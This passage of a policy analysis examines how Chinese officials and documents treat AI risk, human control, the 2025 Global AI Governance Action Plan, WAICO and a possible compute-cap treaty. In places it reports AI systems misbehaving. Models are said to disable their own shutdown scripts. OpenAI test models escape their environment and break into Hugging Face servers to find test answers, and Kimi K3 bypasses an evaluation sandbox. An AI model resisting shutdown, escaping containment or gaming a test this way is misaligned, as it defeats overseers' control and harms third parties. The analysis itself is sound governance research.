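Ding's comparison also implies that a driver whose brakes do not work should not accelerate, and should ease off if already going fast. His remark therefore supports a slowdown only if the existing means of controlling AI are inadequate, and he did not say whether they were in the remarks China Daily quoted. People could quote him against or in favour of slowing down, depending on whether they trusted the monitoring or were convinced by the reports of models disabling their own shutdown scripts, which TC260 later described in Framework 3.0. Xie Feng, China's ambassador in Washington, has used the related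 image of "guardrails and brakes".

The comparison also involves only one car, whereas the difficulty in AI is that several are racing. Ding seems to have seen this, because he went on to warn that competition without order or regulation could become a "grey rhino", a large danger that people can see but ignore. In a race, good brakes may just let a driver take the corners faster, and a driver who brakes alone loses, so the drivers need a common rule. Ding called for responsible governance but did not propose such a rule. Still, he came closest of all these speakers to describing the problem that a reciprocal limit is meant to solve.

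### Paris, Shanghai and New York, 2025

Zhang Guoqing, another vice-premier, attended the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 as Xi's special representative. He told heads of government and company executives that China was willing to work with other countries to promote development, safeguard security and share the benefits of AI. His remark added nothing on how to keep AI under control. China signed the summit's closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. The statement set no limits on frontier models.

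In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang, second to Xi in the Party's ranking, opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China also published its Action Plan. Li said that humans must always control AI and that countries urgently needed more agreement on how to balance development and security. He also warned that AI could become the preserve of a few countries and companies. His main proposal was a world organisation for AI cooperation. His speech raised the question of balance at a higher level than before, but he did not suggest how much development anyone should give up.

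Ma Zhaoxu, the executive vice-minister for foreign affairs, spoke for China in the Security Council's debate of 24 September 2025. According to the United Nations transcript, he called it essential to "ensure that AI remains under human control" and, in the same sentence, to prevent lethal autonomous weapons that operate without human intervention. The surrounding sentences deal with arms races and the military misuse of AI, so human control here mainly means that soldiers and commanders keep control of their weapons.

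Pakistan's defence minister, who spoke immediately before Ma, had said that AI applications without meaningful human control should be prohibited. A country friendly to China could therefore propose a prohibition in the same debate. Ma went nearly as far on weapons, but for AI in general he asked only that states ensure control. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025), omits both human control and autonomous weapons. It mentions only a "bottom line of peaceful utilization and security and controllability", which suggests that the ministry thought this older, vaguer phrase covered everything.

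### Xi in Shanghai, July 2026

Xi's keynote at the World AI Conference on 17 July 2026 is the most authoritative of these statements. The audience included heads of state and government and the heads of international organisations, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Chicago's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). The speech is also unusually good evidence because officials published all of it, in Chinese and English, as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). Xi had made his fullest earlier remarks on AI in Politburo study sessions, and outsiders saw only summaries of them, as Arcesati notes.

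Xi made four recommendations, covering innovation and openness, risk, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. On risk, he said that AI should be "a trusted tool for humanity" and that countries should take seriously its "inherent and secondary risks". He said they should have laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, prevent malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control.

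The term "inherent" may be important because it refers to risks that come from the technology itself, rather than secondary risks, such as unemployment, that come from how society uses AI. Arcesati thinks the distinction may signal that Xi worries about safety flaws in the design of models and about their behaving unpredictably. She does not think it proves that China's leaders share Western safety researchers' concern with alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. An essay published the day before in the Party's leading theoretical journal made her suspect that the leaders have a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgment and power in a society full of AI.

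If that is the idea, a country could fail to keep AI under human control even if every system had a working off switch, because people might hand so many decisions to machines that they could no longer do without them. Rules on where people can use AI would do more to prevent this than limits on training runs, which would do little.

The official English version makes Xi's demands sound somewhat firmer than they are in Chinese. In English, countries should "put in place" the systems for monitoring and response, whereas in Chinese they should "promote the building" of them (推动构建), which they could do without completing any. But the English "line of security" is weaker than the Chinese 安全底线, the security "bottom line" that Zhang Jun had also used.

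The most important difference is in the passage about China's own record, where China "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development" in the English text but has always given equal weight to development and security (发展和安全并重) in the Chinese. A foreign reader of the English would think that Xi had put safety first, whereas a Chinese official would recognise the familiar position that neither goal outranks the other. The next sentence confirms the Chinese version, as Xi wants laws, standards and ethical principles to make the fine steed of AI gallop "with both speed and stability".

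Xi's horse metaphor, like Ding's remark about brakes, can support either slowing down or going fast safely. A careful rider would slow a horse that could not run both fast and steadily, but Xi did not discuss that possibility. He presented good rules as a way to secure both speed and steadiness, which is closer to the interpretation of Ding's remark in which brakes make speed safe.

Near the end of the speech, Xi spoke of preventing "loss of control" (失控). He had already raised the danger in January, at a Politburo study session on future technologies, but Arcesati knows of no earlier occasion when he applied it specifically to AI. He said, roughly, that the more AI advances a thousand *li* in a day, the more correctly people must set its direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control.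 He treats the pace of progress as the starting point and expects safeguards to keep up with it. Someone who wanted a slowdown would instead let AI advance only as fast as the safeguards allowed.

Xi ended his paragraph on risk, directly after discussing human control, by asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. The likely target is the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China on national security grounds. Ma had used almost the same words in 2025, but in his section on openness, alongside supply chains and technological barriers. Xi moved the complaint into the discussion of AI risk. By his account, states concerned about security should therefore oppose a government's efforts to limit another country's AI in the name of safety.

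Xi joined the two demands with "at the same time" (同时), so neither is a condition of the other, and the text does not offer Chinese cooperation on control in exchange for the United States lifting its restrictions. Under his principle, China could, without contradicting itself, accept a cap that both countries observed and could verify, but not one that the United States enforced by withholding chips, because that would put American security above China's.

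Other contributors to the *Forum* saw a change of attitude. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group called the speech a "subtle but meaningful" shift, partly because leaders used to leave safety until the end of their remarks or mention it only in passing. She thinks safety seemed a distant problem while Chinese models lagged and became relevant as they approached the frontier. Her explanation is plausible, but the position of safety in the speech is weak evidence for it, because Zhang Jun had also put safety second in 2023. Xi's own direct reference to loss of control is better evidence.

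Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects the speech to lead to more testing of models before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies can publish. She also notes that Xi is not ready to give up open source, despite the growing danger of releasing powerful models to everyone. His first recommendation encouraged open source. The difficulty in the 2023 Initiative therefore remained, and by 2026 open models, which nobody can recall after release, were far more capable.

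Xi was much more specific about spreading AI than about controlling it. He said that over five years China would offer developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses, help 30 countries to use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings, and work with six regional groupings to build centres for applying AI. Observers could check in 2031 whether China had kept these promises, but Xi gave no date or number for human control. He also celebrated the founding of WAICO, the cooperation organisation that China had proposed the year before.

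### From the wild horse to the fine steed

Xi compared AI to a fine steed that he wanted to run well, whereas Zhang Jun, in 2023, wanted to prevent AI from becoming a wild horse that had slipped its reins (脱缰的野马). The change of metaphor is weak evidence on its own, because the two speakers differ so much in rank, but it matches a difference in what they asked for. Zhang asked companies to avoid developing some technologies. The 2023 Initiative and Xi's 2026 speech also call for control of AI, but neither contains a comparable request.

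In other respects the language became stronger. Zhang had referred to "risks beyond human control", while Xi named loss of control and asked for measures against it. The Initiative left control largely to developers, but in 2026 Xi asked for laws and a system of monitoring and response, which only states can fully provide. Zhang had already asked for warning and response in 2023, but they now had Xi's authority behind them.

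China's position on who may develop AI hardly changed in these three years. Its representatives repeatedly called for equal access and objected to technological barriers, usually in the same speeches in which they asked for human control. They also consistently wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance. This matters for any future limit because China has repeatedly said it would object to rules written by a small group of advanced countries, even if it agreed with their content.

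None of the speakers proposed pausing frontier training, capping its scale, or setting a threshold above which a developer would have to stop. They did not reject these measures in principle either, and nearly everything they said about control would be consistent with a treaty that barred developers from training any model they could not show to be controllable. To write such a treaty, governments would have to agree on what a developer must demonstrate, who would check it, and what would happen to a model that failed. Chinese leaders have asked for testing since 2023, but they have not told an international audience what test result should stop a training run.

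## What the 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan says about risk and restraint

China's Global AI Governance Action Plan came out in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, the day Premier Li Qiang told the conference there that humans must always control AI. One of its thirteen points is entirely about safety. The plan doesn't specify a test result that should stop a training run, though it would have been an obvious place to publish one if China had settled on it. It does contain several measures that governments could use to build a limit.

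### How China issued the plan

The official English text is the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, and Xinhua released the Chinese text on the same day. Both name the Shanghai conference as the publisher, and neither identifies the "we" who put the plan forward. Liu (2025), in the China Daily commentary *A new paradigm*, credits "China and global partners", but the text names no partners. The American National Standards Institute's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) treats the plan simply as a Chinese document and reports that Li announced it.

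Four days later, China's representative at the UN wrote to the Secretary-General to draw his attention to the plan. The UN issued the letter as a General Assembly document, *Carta de fecha 30 de julio de 2025 dirigida al Secretario General* (United Nations, 2025), under an agenda item on the follow-up to conferences in the economic and social fields. This made the plan available to every member, but none had signed it or voted on it.

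The plan's force is political, because other governments can quote it to China. It is neither a treaty nor Chinese law. It gives no Chinese ministry a task, and a laboratory in Beijing would not break any law merely by ignoring all thirteen points.

Three days before China released its plan, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which assigns work to named federal agencies, including the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks. The Chinese plan looks vague by comparison, partly because the two documents have different purposes. The American plan directs a government, whereas the Chinese plan appeals to other countries, which China cannot instruct. China's nearest equivalent to the American plan is the AI Plus programme of the following month, which includes percentages and dates. The Chinese plan proposes neither a threshold nor a date for starting negotiations,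 though an appeal to other countries could include either.

### Thirteen points, one of them on safety

The plan's first four points cover seizing opportunities, innovation, industry and digital infrastructure, and do not mention risk. The next five cover open source, data, energy, standards and the public sector, and most combine a call for growth with some safeguard. Point 10 is the only one devoted to safety. The last three cover the UN, help for developing countries, and exchanges among companies and experts.

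The plan contains neither the phrase "human control" nor "loss of control". The nearest term is the vaguer "controllability" (可控性). This is surprising, given what Li said that day and what Xi's 2023 Initiative contained. China had probably not dropped its demand for human control, because in November 2025 it submitted the full Initiative to a UN panel on science and technology (UNCTAD, *Contribution by China*, 2025). But someone who read only the Action Plan would not learn that China's leaders worry about machines escaping human control.

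### The provisions on risk

Most sentences in the Chinese text have no grammatical subject, which is normal in Chinese policy documents. The translators added "we need to", so the English reads as though some group had accepted a duty. The verbs also vary considerably in strength. To "establish" something (建立) is a definite task, while a promise to "explore" it (探索) can be met by discussion alone.

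| Provision | Who is to act | Main Chinese verb | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (point 10) | Not stated | 开展, carry out | "Timely" |
| Categorised and tiered management (10) | Not stated | 探索, explore | None |
| Testing and evaluation system (10) | Not stated | 建立, establish | None |
| Threat information and emergency response (10) | Not stated | 推进, advance | None |
| Data security in training (10) | Not stated | 加强, strengthen | None |
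| Secure development standards (10) | Not stated | 实施, implement | None |
| Traceability of AI services (10) | Not stated | 探索, explore | None |
| Technical standards (8) | Standards bodies and industry | 加快推进, speed up | None |
| Safety assessment of public-sector AI (9) | Public sectors of all countries | 进行, conduct | "Regularly" |
| Safety guidelines for open source (5) | Not stated | 落实, implement | None |
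| Mutual recognition of safety tests (12) | Leading AI countries | 鼓励, encourage | None |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (11) | Not stated | 支持, support | "Early" |

No provision in the plan has a threshold, a calendar deadline or a check on compliance. The only year in the text is 2030, which is part of the name of the UN's development agenda.

The Action Plan's measures on assessment, tiers and testing belong together, because assessments and tests show which tier of danger a model belongs in. As in the 2023 Initiative, China did not define the tiers or attach any consequence to them. The Action Plan proposes to *establish* testing but only to *explore* tiers, so it makes a firmer commitment to finding out how dangerous a model is than to treating dangerous models differently.

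The results are meant to feed into a safety governance framework, described as "widely recognized" in the English text and as having "broad consensus" (广泛共识) in the Chinese. A framework can be widely recognised even if one or two important countries reject it, but broad consensus is harder to claim if one of those countries is the United States or China.

The Action Plan's English text refers loosely to "the sharing of information", but the Chinese text refers to mechanisms for sharing *threat* information and handling emergencies. Such a mechanism would be very useful if a laboratory found that its new model could break out of its sandbox, because it might warn laboratories elsewhere before their models did the same. But the plan does not specify what a laboratory must report or how soon, and a government that received the warning would have no right to ask for the training to stop.

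Secure development standards are the only measure in point 10 that clearly applies to how a company builds a model. "Implement" is a strong verb, but the plan does not identify the standards. Traceability applies to AI services and is meant to prevent misuse. It would help police find out who used a chatbot to write malware, but it would not cover a company that trained a powerful model and kept it in-house, because there would be no service to trace.

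The data provisions do apply to training, since they cover the collection of training data and "model generation". An official enforcing them would check that the data was secure and personal information was protected, but could approve a model without assessing its capabilities. The English plan mentions enforcement only once, in point 9, where governments are to "strictly enforce" data and privacy protection. The Chinese verb there, 遵守, means "comply with", so the mention of enforcement comes from the translation.

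Point 8 of the plan supports dialogue among national standards bodies and relies on three international organisations: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), ISO and IEC. These organisations' standards are generally voluntary unless a government writes them into law. They could still matter a great deal, because any limit on dangerous capabilities would need an agreed way to measure those capabilities. The English translation uses "security" for *anquan* here and "safety" in point 10, so it is unclear whether point 8 means protection from hackers or from accidents. The plan also calls for standards that balance technological progress, risk prevention and social ethics, but does not say which should prevail in a conflict.

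The most definite duty in the plan is for hospitals, schools and transport authorities to regularly assess the AI systems they use. In the preceding sentence, the same bodies are told to prioritize deploying AI. The plan has no instructions for what a hospital should do if its system fails.

Much of point 5 of the plan encourages countries to share technology, but its last clause limits the open flow to "non-sensitive" (非敏感) resources, which implies that some technology is too sensitive to share freely. If the weights of a very dangerous model counted as sensitive, a government could cite this clause to justify blocking their publication. The plan does not specify who decides what is sensitive, and the US government could use the same word to defend its chip controls.

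Mutual recognition means that one country accepts another's safety tests without repeating them. China proposed it to help leading countries support poorer ones, which often cannot afford to test large models. Between China and the United States, it would mean that neither side had to give its models to the other's testers. But each would have to trust the other's results, and inspections are useful when that trust is missing.

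**The United Nations.** Point 11 makes the UN the "main channel" and supports two new bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The plan expresses only the hope that they will hold "meaningful discussions". The General Assembly adopted the terms of reference for both on 26 August 2025, in a process that the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement, had already begun. The Dialogue first met in July 2026, according to Magliveras (2026), a Greek professor of international law. He thinks that neither body can produce binding rules and notes that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate AI.

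### What the plan leaves out

Five kinds of restraint are missing from both the Chinese and the English text:

- **A pause or slowdown.** The drafters wanted to accelerate infrastructure and encourage "bold experimentation".
- **A compute limit.** Computing power appears as something to build, share and make more energy-efficient.
- **A prohibited capability.** The plan opposes misuse in general but does not bar any system from copying itself, deceiving its developers or attacking networks.
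- **Inspection.** Nobody receives a right to enter a data centre or demand a company's records.
- **A penalty.** Neither a state nor a company loses anything by ignoring the plan.

The plan also omits military AI. These omissions mean the plan is not an offer of restraint, but they are only weak evidence of what China would refuse. The plan was largely an appeal to developing countries, few of which could reach a compute cap, and governments rarely make concessions before they are offered something in return.

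### A compute treaty, tested against the plan

Suppose a group of states drafted a treaty with two main articles. The first bans training runs above 10^27 arithmetic operations in every country. The second requires states to declare their large data centres and admit inspectors from a UN agency, who may examine records of how the chips have been used.

A Chinese negotiator who wanted to sign could find a good deal of support in the plan. The cap would set the boundary of a top tier, which is one form of the "tiered management" in point 10. A UN agency would fit point 11, which calls for the UN to be the main channel. Declaring large data centres would be a form of information sharing, although the plan refers only to sharing information about threats.

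Even point 4, which is about building infrastructure, would help, because it calls for a unified standard for computing power, which the treaty would need. Many AI chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so states would have to agree on how to count operations. They would also have to monitor how long runs last, because an inspector could not tell from the number of chips alone whether anyone had broken the treaty. If a data centre has 100,000 chips and each performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10^19, and a single run would reach the cap in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. With a million chips, it would take 29 days.

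A negotiator who wanted to refuse could also quote the plan, though some of its points conflict with the treaty less than they seem to. Point 4 calls for building data centres faster, but the treaty limits only the size of a single training run, so a country could still build any number of data centres to run models already in use. Point 1 encourages joint exploration of "cutting-edge innovations", which conflicts with the cap only insofar as innovation needs ever larger runs. Point 2 calls for removing technology barriers. Like Xi's 2026 speech, it would count against a common cap only if the United States enforced the cap by withholding chips.

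The strongest support for refusing a treaty to limit AI is in point 11, which calls for respect for "national sovereignty and developmental differences". The sovereignty language rules out only imposed inspections of Chinese data centres, because a state that ratifies a treaty consents to its inspections, as states do with nuclear inspectors. "Developmental differences" may be a bigger obstacle. Developing countries have long argued for lighter duties in climate negotiations on similar grounds, and China could ask for a higher cap or a later start until it had caught up. The United States would be unlikely to accept that.

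On other matters the plan gives neither negotiator anything to quote:

- It does not suggest a number for the cap, or evidence that should raise or lower it.
- It does not cover a company that downloads an open model and trains it further. If only the new operations count, several companies could together carry one model far past the cap.
- It does not say what inspectors may see, which matters because training records contain trade secrets.
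- It does not say whether military data centres would be open to inspectors.
- It does not say what should happen after a violation, or whether China may stop complying if the United States cheats.

China could therefore sign the first article without contradicting its plan. It could also sign the second, though this would go well beyond the plan, which asks states to trust one another's tests but does not ask them to check one another's conduct.

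### From the plan to an organisation

Since then China has mostly carried out the parts of the plan that concern development. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (the state planning agency) and other departments issued a further plan for international AI cooperation. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) lists eight areas in the new plan, starting with data, computing power and open source.

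The biggest result is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Action Plan does not mention it, but Li proposed it in his speech on the same day. Xi took up the proposal at the APEC summit that November, and preparations were under way by June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). A review of the plan's first year, also from Fudan University, lists how China was carrying it out: links with multilateral bodies, open models, training projects, digital infrastructure and industrial uses. The list does not include safety testing, although the review recommends that long-term help for developing countries include safety-testing tools.

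On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai, where the organisation has its headquarters. The signatories included Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. Xi announced the organisation's creation the next day. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

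Eight more countries soon joined. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists 37 members, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. They include Brazil, South Africa, Iran and Vietnam, but not the United States, Britain, Japan, India or any member of the European Union. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38.

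Caixin Global (2026) notes that WAICO operates outside the UN system. This is in tension with the plan, which made the UN the main channel, although the agreement tasks WAICO with promoting convergence with the UN's work.

### Whether WAICO could set or monitor a limit

According to Magliveras, Article 2 of the agreement gives WAICO four purposes: making AI available to all, expanding cooperation, narrowing the gap between rich and poor countries, and addressing risks together. Article 3 limits it to civilian AI and lists its functions, which include matching the supply of AI with demand, building capacity, encouraging open source, and aligning members' "governance rules and technical standards". The RCC, a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, names only standards, interoperability and open source as WAICO's main functions in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization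 Established* (2026).

A compute cap could count as a governance rule, so WAICO's Council, where members take decisions, could probably discuss and recommend one. Magliveras goes further and suggests that WAICO might issue legally binding principles without a new treaty. This seems doubtful, because international organisations can usually bind their members only where their charters allow it, and the functions he lists are aligning, coordinating, sharing and building consensus. They don't include inspecting members, collecting declarations from them or penalising them. The Council can set up subsidiary bodies, and one could work on how to measure training runs, but it would need members' permission to examine any.

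A cap would be possible under the voting rules. The Council needs two-thirds of its members present and seeks consensus, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and if all of them voted, 18 could adopt a decision. Magliveras worries that a single vote might be enough if only the minimum of three states had ratified. That could happen only if two members attended and one abstained, since two-thirds of two is more than one. A member that disliked a decision could also leave with a year's notice, so even a binding cap would only delay a determined state.

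Three days after the signing, China's state news agency, Xinhua, described WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation that would not place "unnecessary constraints and limits" (不必要的约束和限制) on any country's AI development. The wording allows for necessary limits, but it was plainly meant to reassure prospective members.

The agreement enters into force after three ratifications. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, at the session described in Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Its one-sentence decision attached no conditions. Three days later, the foreign ministry's Guo Jiakun said China had been the first to ratify. In the remarks Xinhua carried, he described WAICO as still being set up and said it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

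Any state may apply to join WAICO, including the United States. But while the United States stays out, a cap adopted by WAICO would restrain Chinese laboratories but not American ones. That would be very close to a unilateral halt, the kind of pause that Chinese opponents have the best reasons to reject.

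## Loss of control in Party journals and official risk documents

WAICO's founders gave it no power to stop a training run. Exactly four months after they signed its agreement, *Qiushi* published a warning that AI could threaten human survival, the kind of danger that such a power would be meant to address. By then, Chinese officials had been writing about loss of control for two years, first in a technical catalogue of risks and later in Party publications. They did not always mean the same thing by the term, and they attributed the risk to different causes.

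### What *shikong* can mean

"Loss of control" translates *shikong* (失控), an everyday word also used for a skidding car or a panicking crowd. Chinese officials apply it to AI problems of very different scales. In their May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, the CAC and other agencies listed "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and system vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. There it seems to mean an agent doing something its user did not intend. The agencies asked developers to improve their ability to detect, interrupt, block and recover from such behaviour. These measures are sensible if people are still in charge, but they would not work on a system that has permanently escaped human control, which other official texts discuss.

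### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The idea of a permanent escape entered official documents through TC260's framework, first published in September 2024. Asia Growth Partners' *AI Safety Governance Framework* explains that TC260 separated risks inherent in the technology, such as poor interpretability and vulnerability to attacks, from risks that arise when people apply it. TC260 divided the second group into network, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. It put loss of control under ethics, and so treated an escape as a consequence of using AI rather than a flaw in how developers build it.

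In a short passage, TC260 wrote that nobody could rule out a future AI obtaining outside resources on its own, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking power, so that it competed with humans for control. The measures in version 1.0 were much more modest by comparison. TC260 wanted AI systems in important fields, such as government and critical infrastructure, to have efficient emergency controls, and users to be able to switch quickly to manual or traditional methods after an accident. Switching to manual methods could help a hospital whose diagnostic software failed, but it would not help much against a system that was copying itself onto other people's computers.

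Version 2.0, from September 2025, made the scenario more specific by describing a sudden leap in intelligence, larger than anyone expected, after which the AI would acquire resources, replicate and seek power. Such a leap would leave no period in which people could watch a model become gradually more dangerous and revise their rules, as supporters of agile governance hope to do. TC260 also added a governing principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The CAC later published on its website an expert's interpretation that referred to "AI breaking loose" and said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development. A Chinese regulator had therefore published a warning about human survival before *Qiushi* did, although only as an expert's comment on a non-binding document.

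TC260's circuit breakers and "one-click control" would help only if a person could use them in time and the model had not already disabled them. A developer who took the sudden leap seriously would want to detect it in advance, for instance by stopping a training run at intervals to test the model. According to The Straits Times, China's standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments, which leaves developers free not to. This may change, since Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a UN meeting in August 2026 that China was speeding up research on broader AI legislation.

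In these versions, the danger of losing control comes from what the technology might become. The scenario involves no particular company or country, and the danger would be the same if a Chinese laboratory built the system.

### Qing Yuan's warning in *Qiushi*

Qing Yuan (青原) published an article in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026, mostly about why governments find it hard to govern AI together. A paragraph on cross-border risks lists forged recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems in several cities, and military algorithms that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan then calls it "more alarming" that frontier models already show signs of slipping human constraints. The article says that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and there might even be major risks to human survival.

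Qing Yuan presents the signs of slipping constraints as fact, without giving an example, but the divergent goals and the threat to survival only as possibilities. The warning is one sentence in a long article, but Qing Yuan uses the phrase "more alarming" to rank the danger above cyberattacks and military accidents, which most governments already take very seriously.

Readers disagree about what 智能爆发 means. English-speaking researchers use "intelligence explosion" for a runaway process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still. The usual Chinese term for this is 智能爆炸, which uses the word for a bomb going off. 爆发 is broader and can describe a volcanic eruption, an epidemic or a boom in sales. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that some Chinese readers therefore understand 智能爆发 as a looser "intelligence burst", which might mean only that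 AI is improving very fast.

The rest of the article supports the stronger meaning, though not conclusively. Two paragraphs depend on AI's capacity for "autonomous iteration", and Qing Yuan writes that advanced agents already show complex features of continuous self-evolution, so traditional assessments cannot predict the limits of their abilities. This is close to recursive self-improvement, which Chinese laboratories openly say they want. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu hopes that its next model will be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". If Qing Yuan meant an explosion in the technical sense, he is warning about something Chinese companies are trying to do. The looser translation makes this implication much weaker, but the sentence mentions a threat to human survival in both translations.

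Many of Qing Yuan's recommendations, including monitoring and emergency response, repeat Xi's July speech almost word for word. Qing Yuan also calls for better tools to detect dangerous models, trace security flaws and identify deepfakes, and for developers to share these tools as open source.

In the sentence most relevant to limits, Qing Yuan asks governments to leave reasonable room for industry to run trials and let AI show its full value to the economy, and also to draw "uncrossable" safety red lines. The two requests are compatible because a red line does not limit a company's speed, but Qing Yuan proposes no specific line. Qing Yuan also defends each country's right to choose its own way of governing AI and opposes imposing a single regulatory template, so a red line binding every developer in the world would have to be an exception to that right.

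Qing Yuan says that technology keeps running ahead of governance and proposes that governments speed up their own work, so that innovation and risk control advance "in step" (同步推进). The article never asks anyone to slow the technology down, and it does not consider what should happen if governments cannot keep up.

This omission is more serious because Qing Yuan wants countries to start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects (climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster relief and public services). Qing Yuan argues that rival blocs are unlikely to reach a full agreement soon and should first build trust through projects with visible results. This approach is reasonable, since a negotiation that begins with the hardest subject may collapse. Qing Yuan observes that mistrust between the great powers has already obstructed work on military AI and joint risk assessment.

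But Qing Yuan's article leaves the most alarming risk until last. Qing Yuan also complains that a single global technical standard can take years to negotiate while AI changes daily. If frontier models are already slipping human constraints, there may not be time for several years of cooperation on flood forecasts first. Trust gained in forecasting floods also might not persuade either side to let the other inspect its training runs. Qing Yuan could answer that emergency talks can take place alongside the easy projects, and the article does recommend long-term dialogue on autonomous weapons and the governance of algorithms. Even so, someone following its advice would not put a limit on frontier training near the top of the agenda.

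jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan considers the journal's warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

Good evidence supports Sheehan's judgment. *People's Daily* had discussed superintelligence in January 2026, but in a conversation between its commentator Peng Fei and Zeng Yi, who has warned about AI for years and speaks for himself. Qing Yuan's warning does not come from a named scientist whose opinions the editors could disown. The editors also did not seem to regret publishing it. On 27 November the journal's website ran an abridged version that kept the sentence about human survival word for word but left out all the remedies, including the room for trials and the advice to start with easier subjects.

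Even if the article expresses only the journal's view, its importance depends partly on who wrote it. The byline appears to be a pen name. If it belongs to the journal's staff, the article gives the view of the Central Committee's own editors, which would count for more than an outside scholar's opinion.

Still, the sceptics are right about policy, since the article gives no ministry a task and its measures were already in Xi's speech. Chinese officials can probably speak of human survival at meetings more safely now that they can cite *Qiushi*. A TC260 or State Council document that took up the warning and assigned somebody to act on it would be better evidence of a change.

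### Whose fault it is

Qing Yuan treats loss of control as a product of the technology, but blames politics for the failure to deal with it. Qing Yuan's first main complaint is that the world lacks common rules. In the article's example, countries have no shared standard for reporting software flaws, and in 2026 this delayed the response to faults in widely used open models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. The second is that "individual countries" impose export controls, bypass the UN and form small clubs. Qing Yuan does not name these countries, though most Chinese readers would know which ones are meant, and does not blame American companies.

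The *Qiushi* website had been much more direct on 24 July 2026, when it published Zhong Yan's commentary. Its title asks who should "carry the pot" (a Chinese idiom for taking the blame) if AI gets out of control. The commentary responded to a break-in at Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, could find and exploit security flaws. Its researchers relaxed the safety restrictions to measure the models' full ability, but did not give them direct internet access. The models used a flaw to get out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold material about the test, and broke into its servers to look for it. Zhong Yan compares them to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

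Zhong Yan first gives a technical explanation, accepting OpenAI's account that the models had no malice and were pursuing too narrow a goal. The commentary retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that turns the earth into paperclips because making them is its only aim. It also points out that an agent may take hundreds or thousands of small steps, and that making everything it says safe does not guarantee that what it finally does is safe. This is a good summary of why researchers worry about capable agents, and none of it applies only to American ones.

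Zhong Yan also blames policy, arguing that the European Union regulates so strictly that it hinders innovation, while the United States lets the market lead and pays little attention to safety, so that AI is very likely to "derail", as the break-in illustrates. This argument has some merit, because a law requiring stronger containment might have kept the models inside. However, it is not clear that China's own filing rule would have covered an internal test of an unreleased model either. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026, a few weeks after the commentary, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the sandbox in which Britain's AI Security Institute was testing it. This was less serious than breaking into another company's servers, but US policy does not easily explain it, whereas Zhong Yan's first explanation fits both incidents.

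Hugging Face used Z.AI's GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, to investigate the break-in because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful. Chinese developers often defend open models by arguing that security teams can inspect and adapt them, but attackers could adapt them too.

Among other remedies, Zhong Yan asks the world's leading AI companies to approach research and development with prudence and fit their models with the necessary guardrails. The call for prudence comes closer to urging restraint in building AI than anything in Qing Yuan's article. But Zhong Yan also insists that the answer is by no means to refuse to develop and use AI, something few of the people who want limits on frontier AI are asking for.

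### The state security minister's six risks

The minister, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security in a September 2026 article in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine that the CAC manages. His article contained one of three official lists of AI risks released within two weeks. Wang Lihong, a CAC official, described five risks at a press conference on 1 September, according to Jiemian's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026), and TC260 issued Framework 3.0 the day after Chen's article appeared.

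Chen's six risks are threats to political security, cyberattacks, espionage, technological monopoly, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. Loss of control is not among them, and The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) notes that Chen does not mention human extinction. He comes closest to discussing loss of control under social governance, where he writes that automated decisions make it hard to say who is responsible and that existing laws have not kept up with AI, but both problems can arise while people still control AI.

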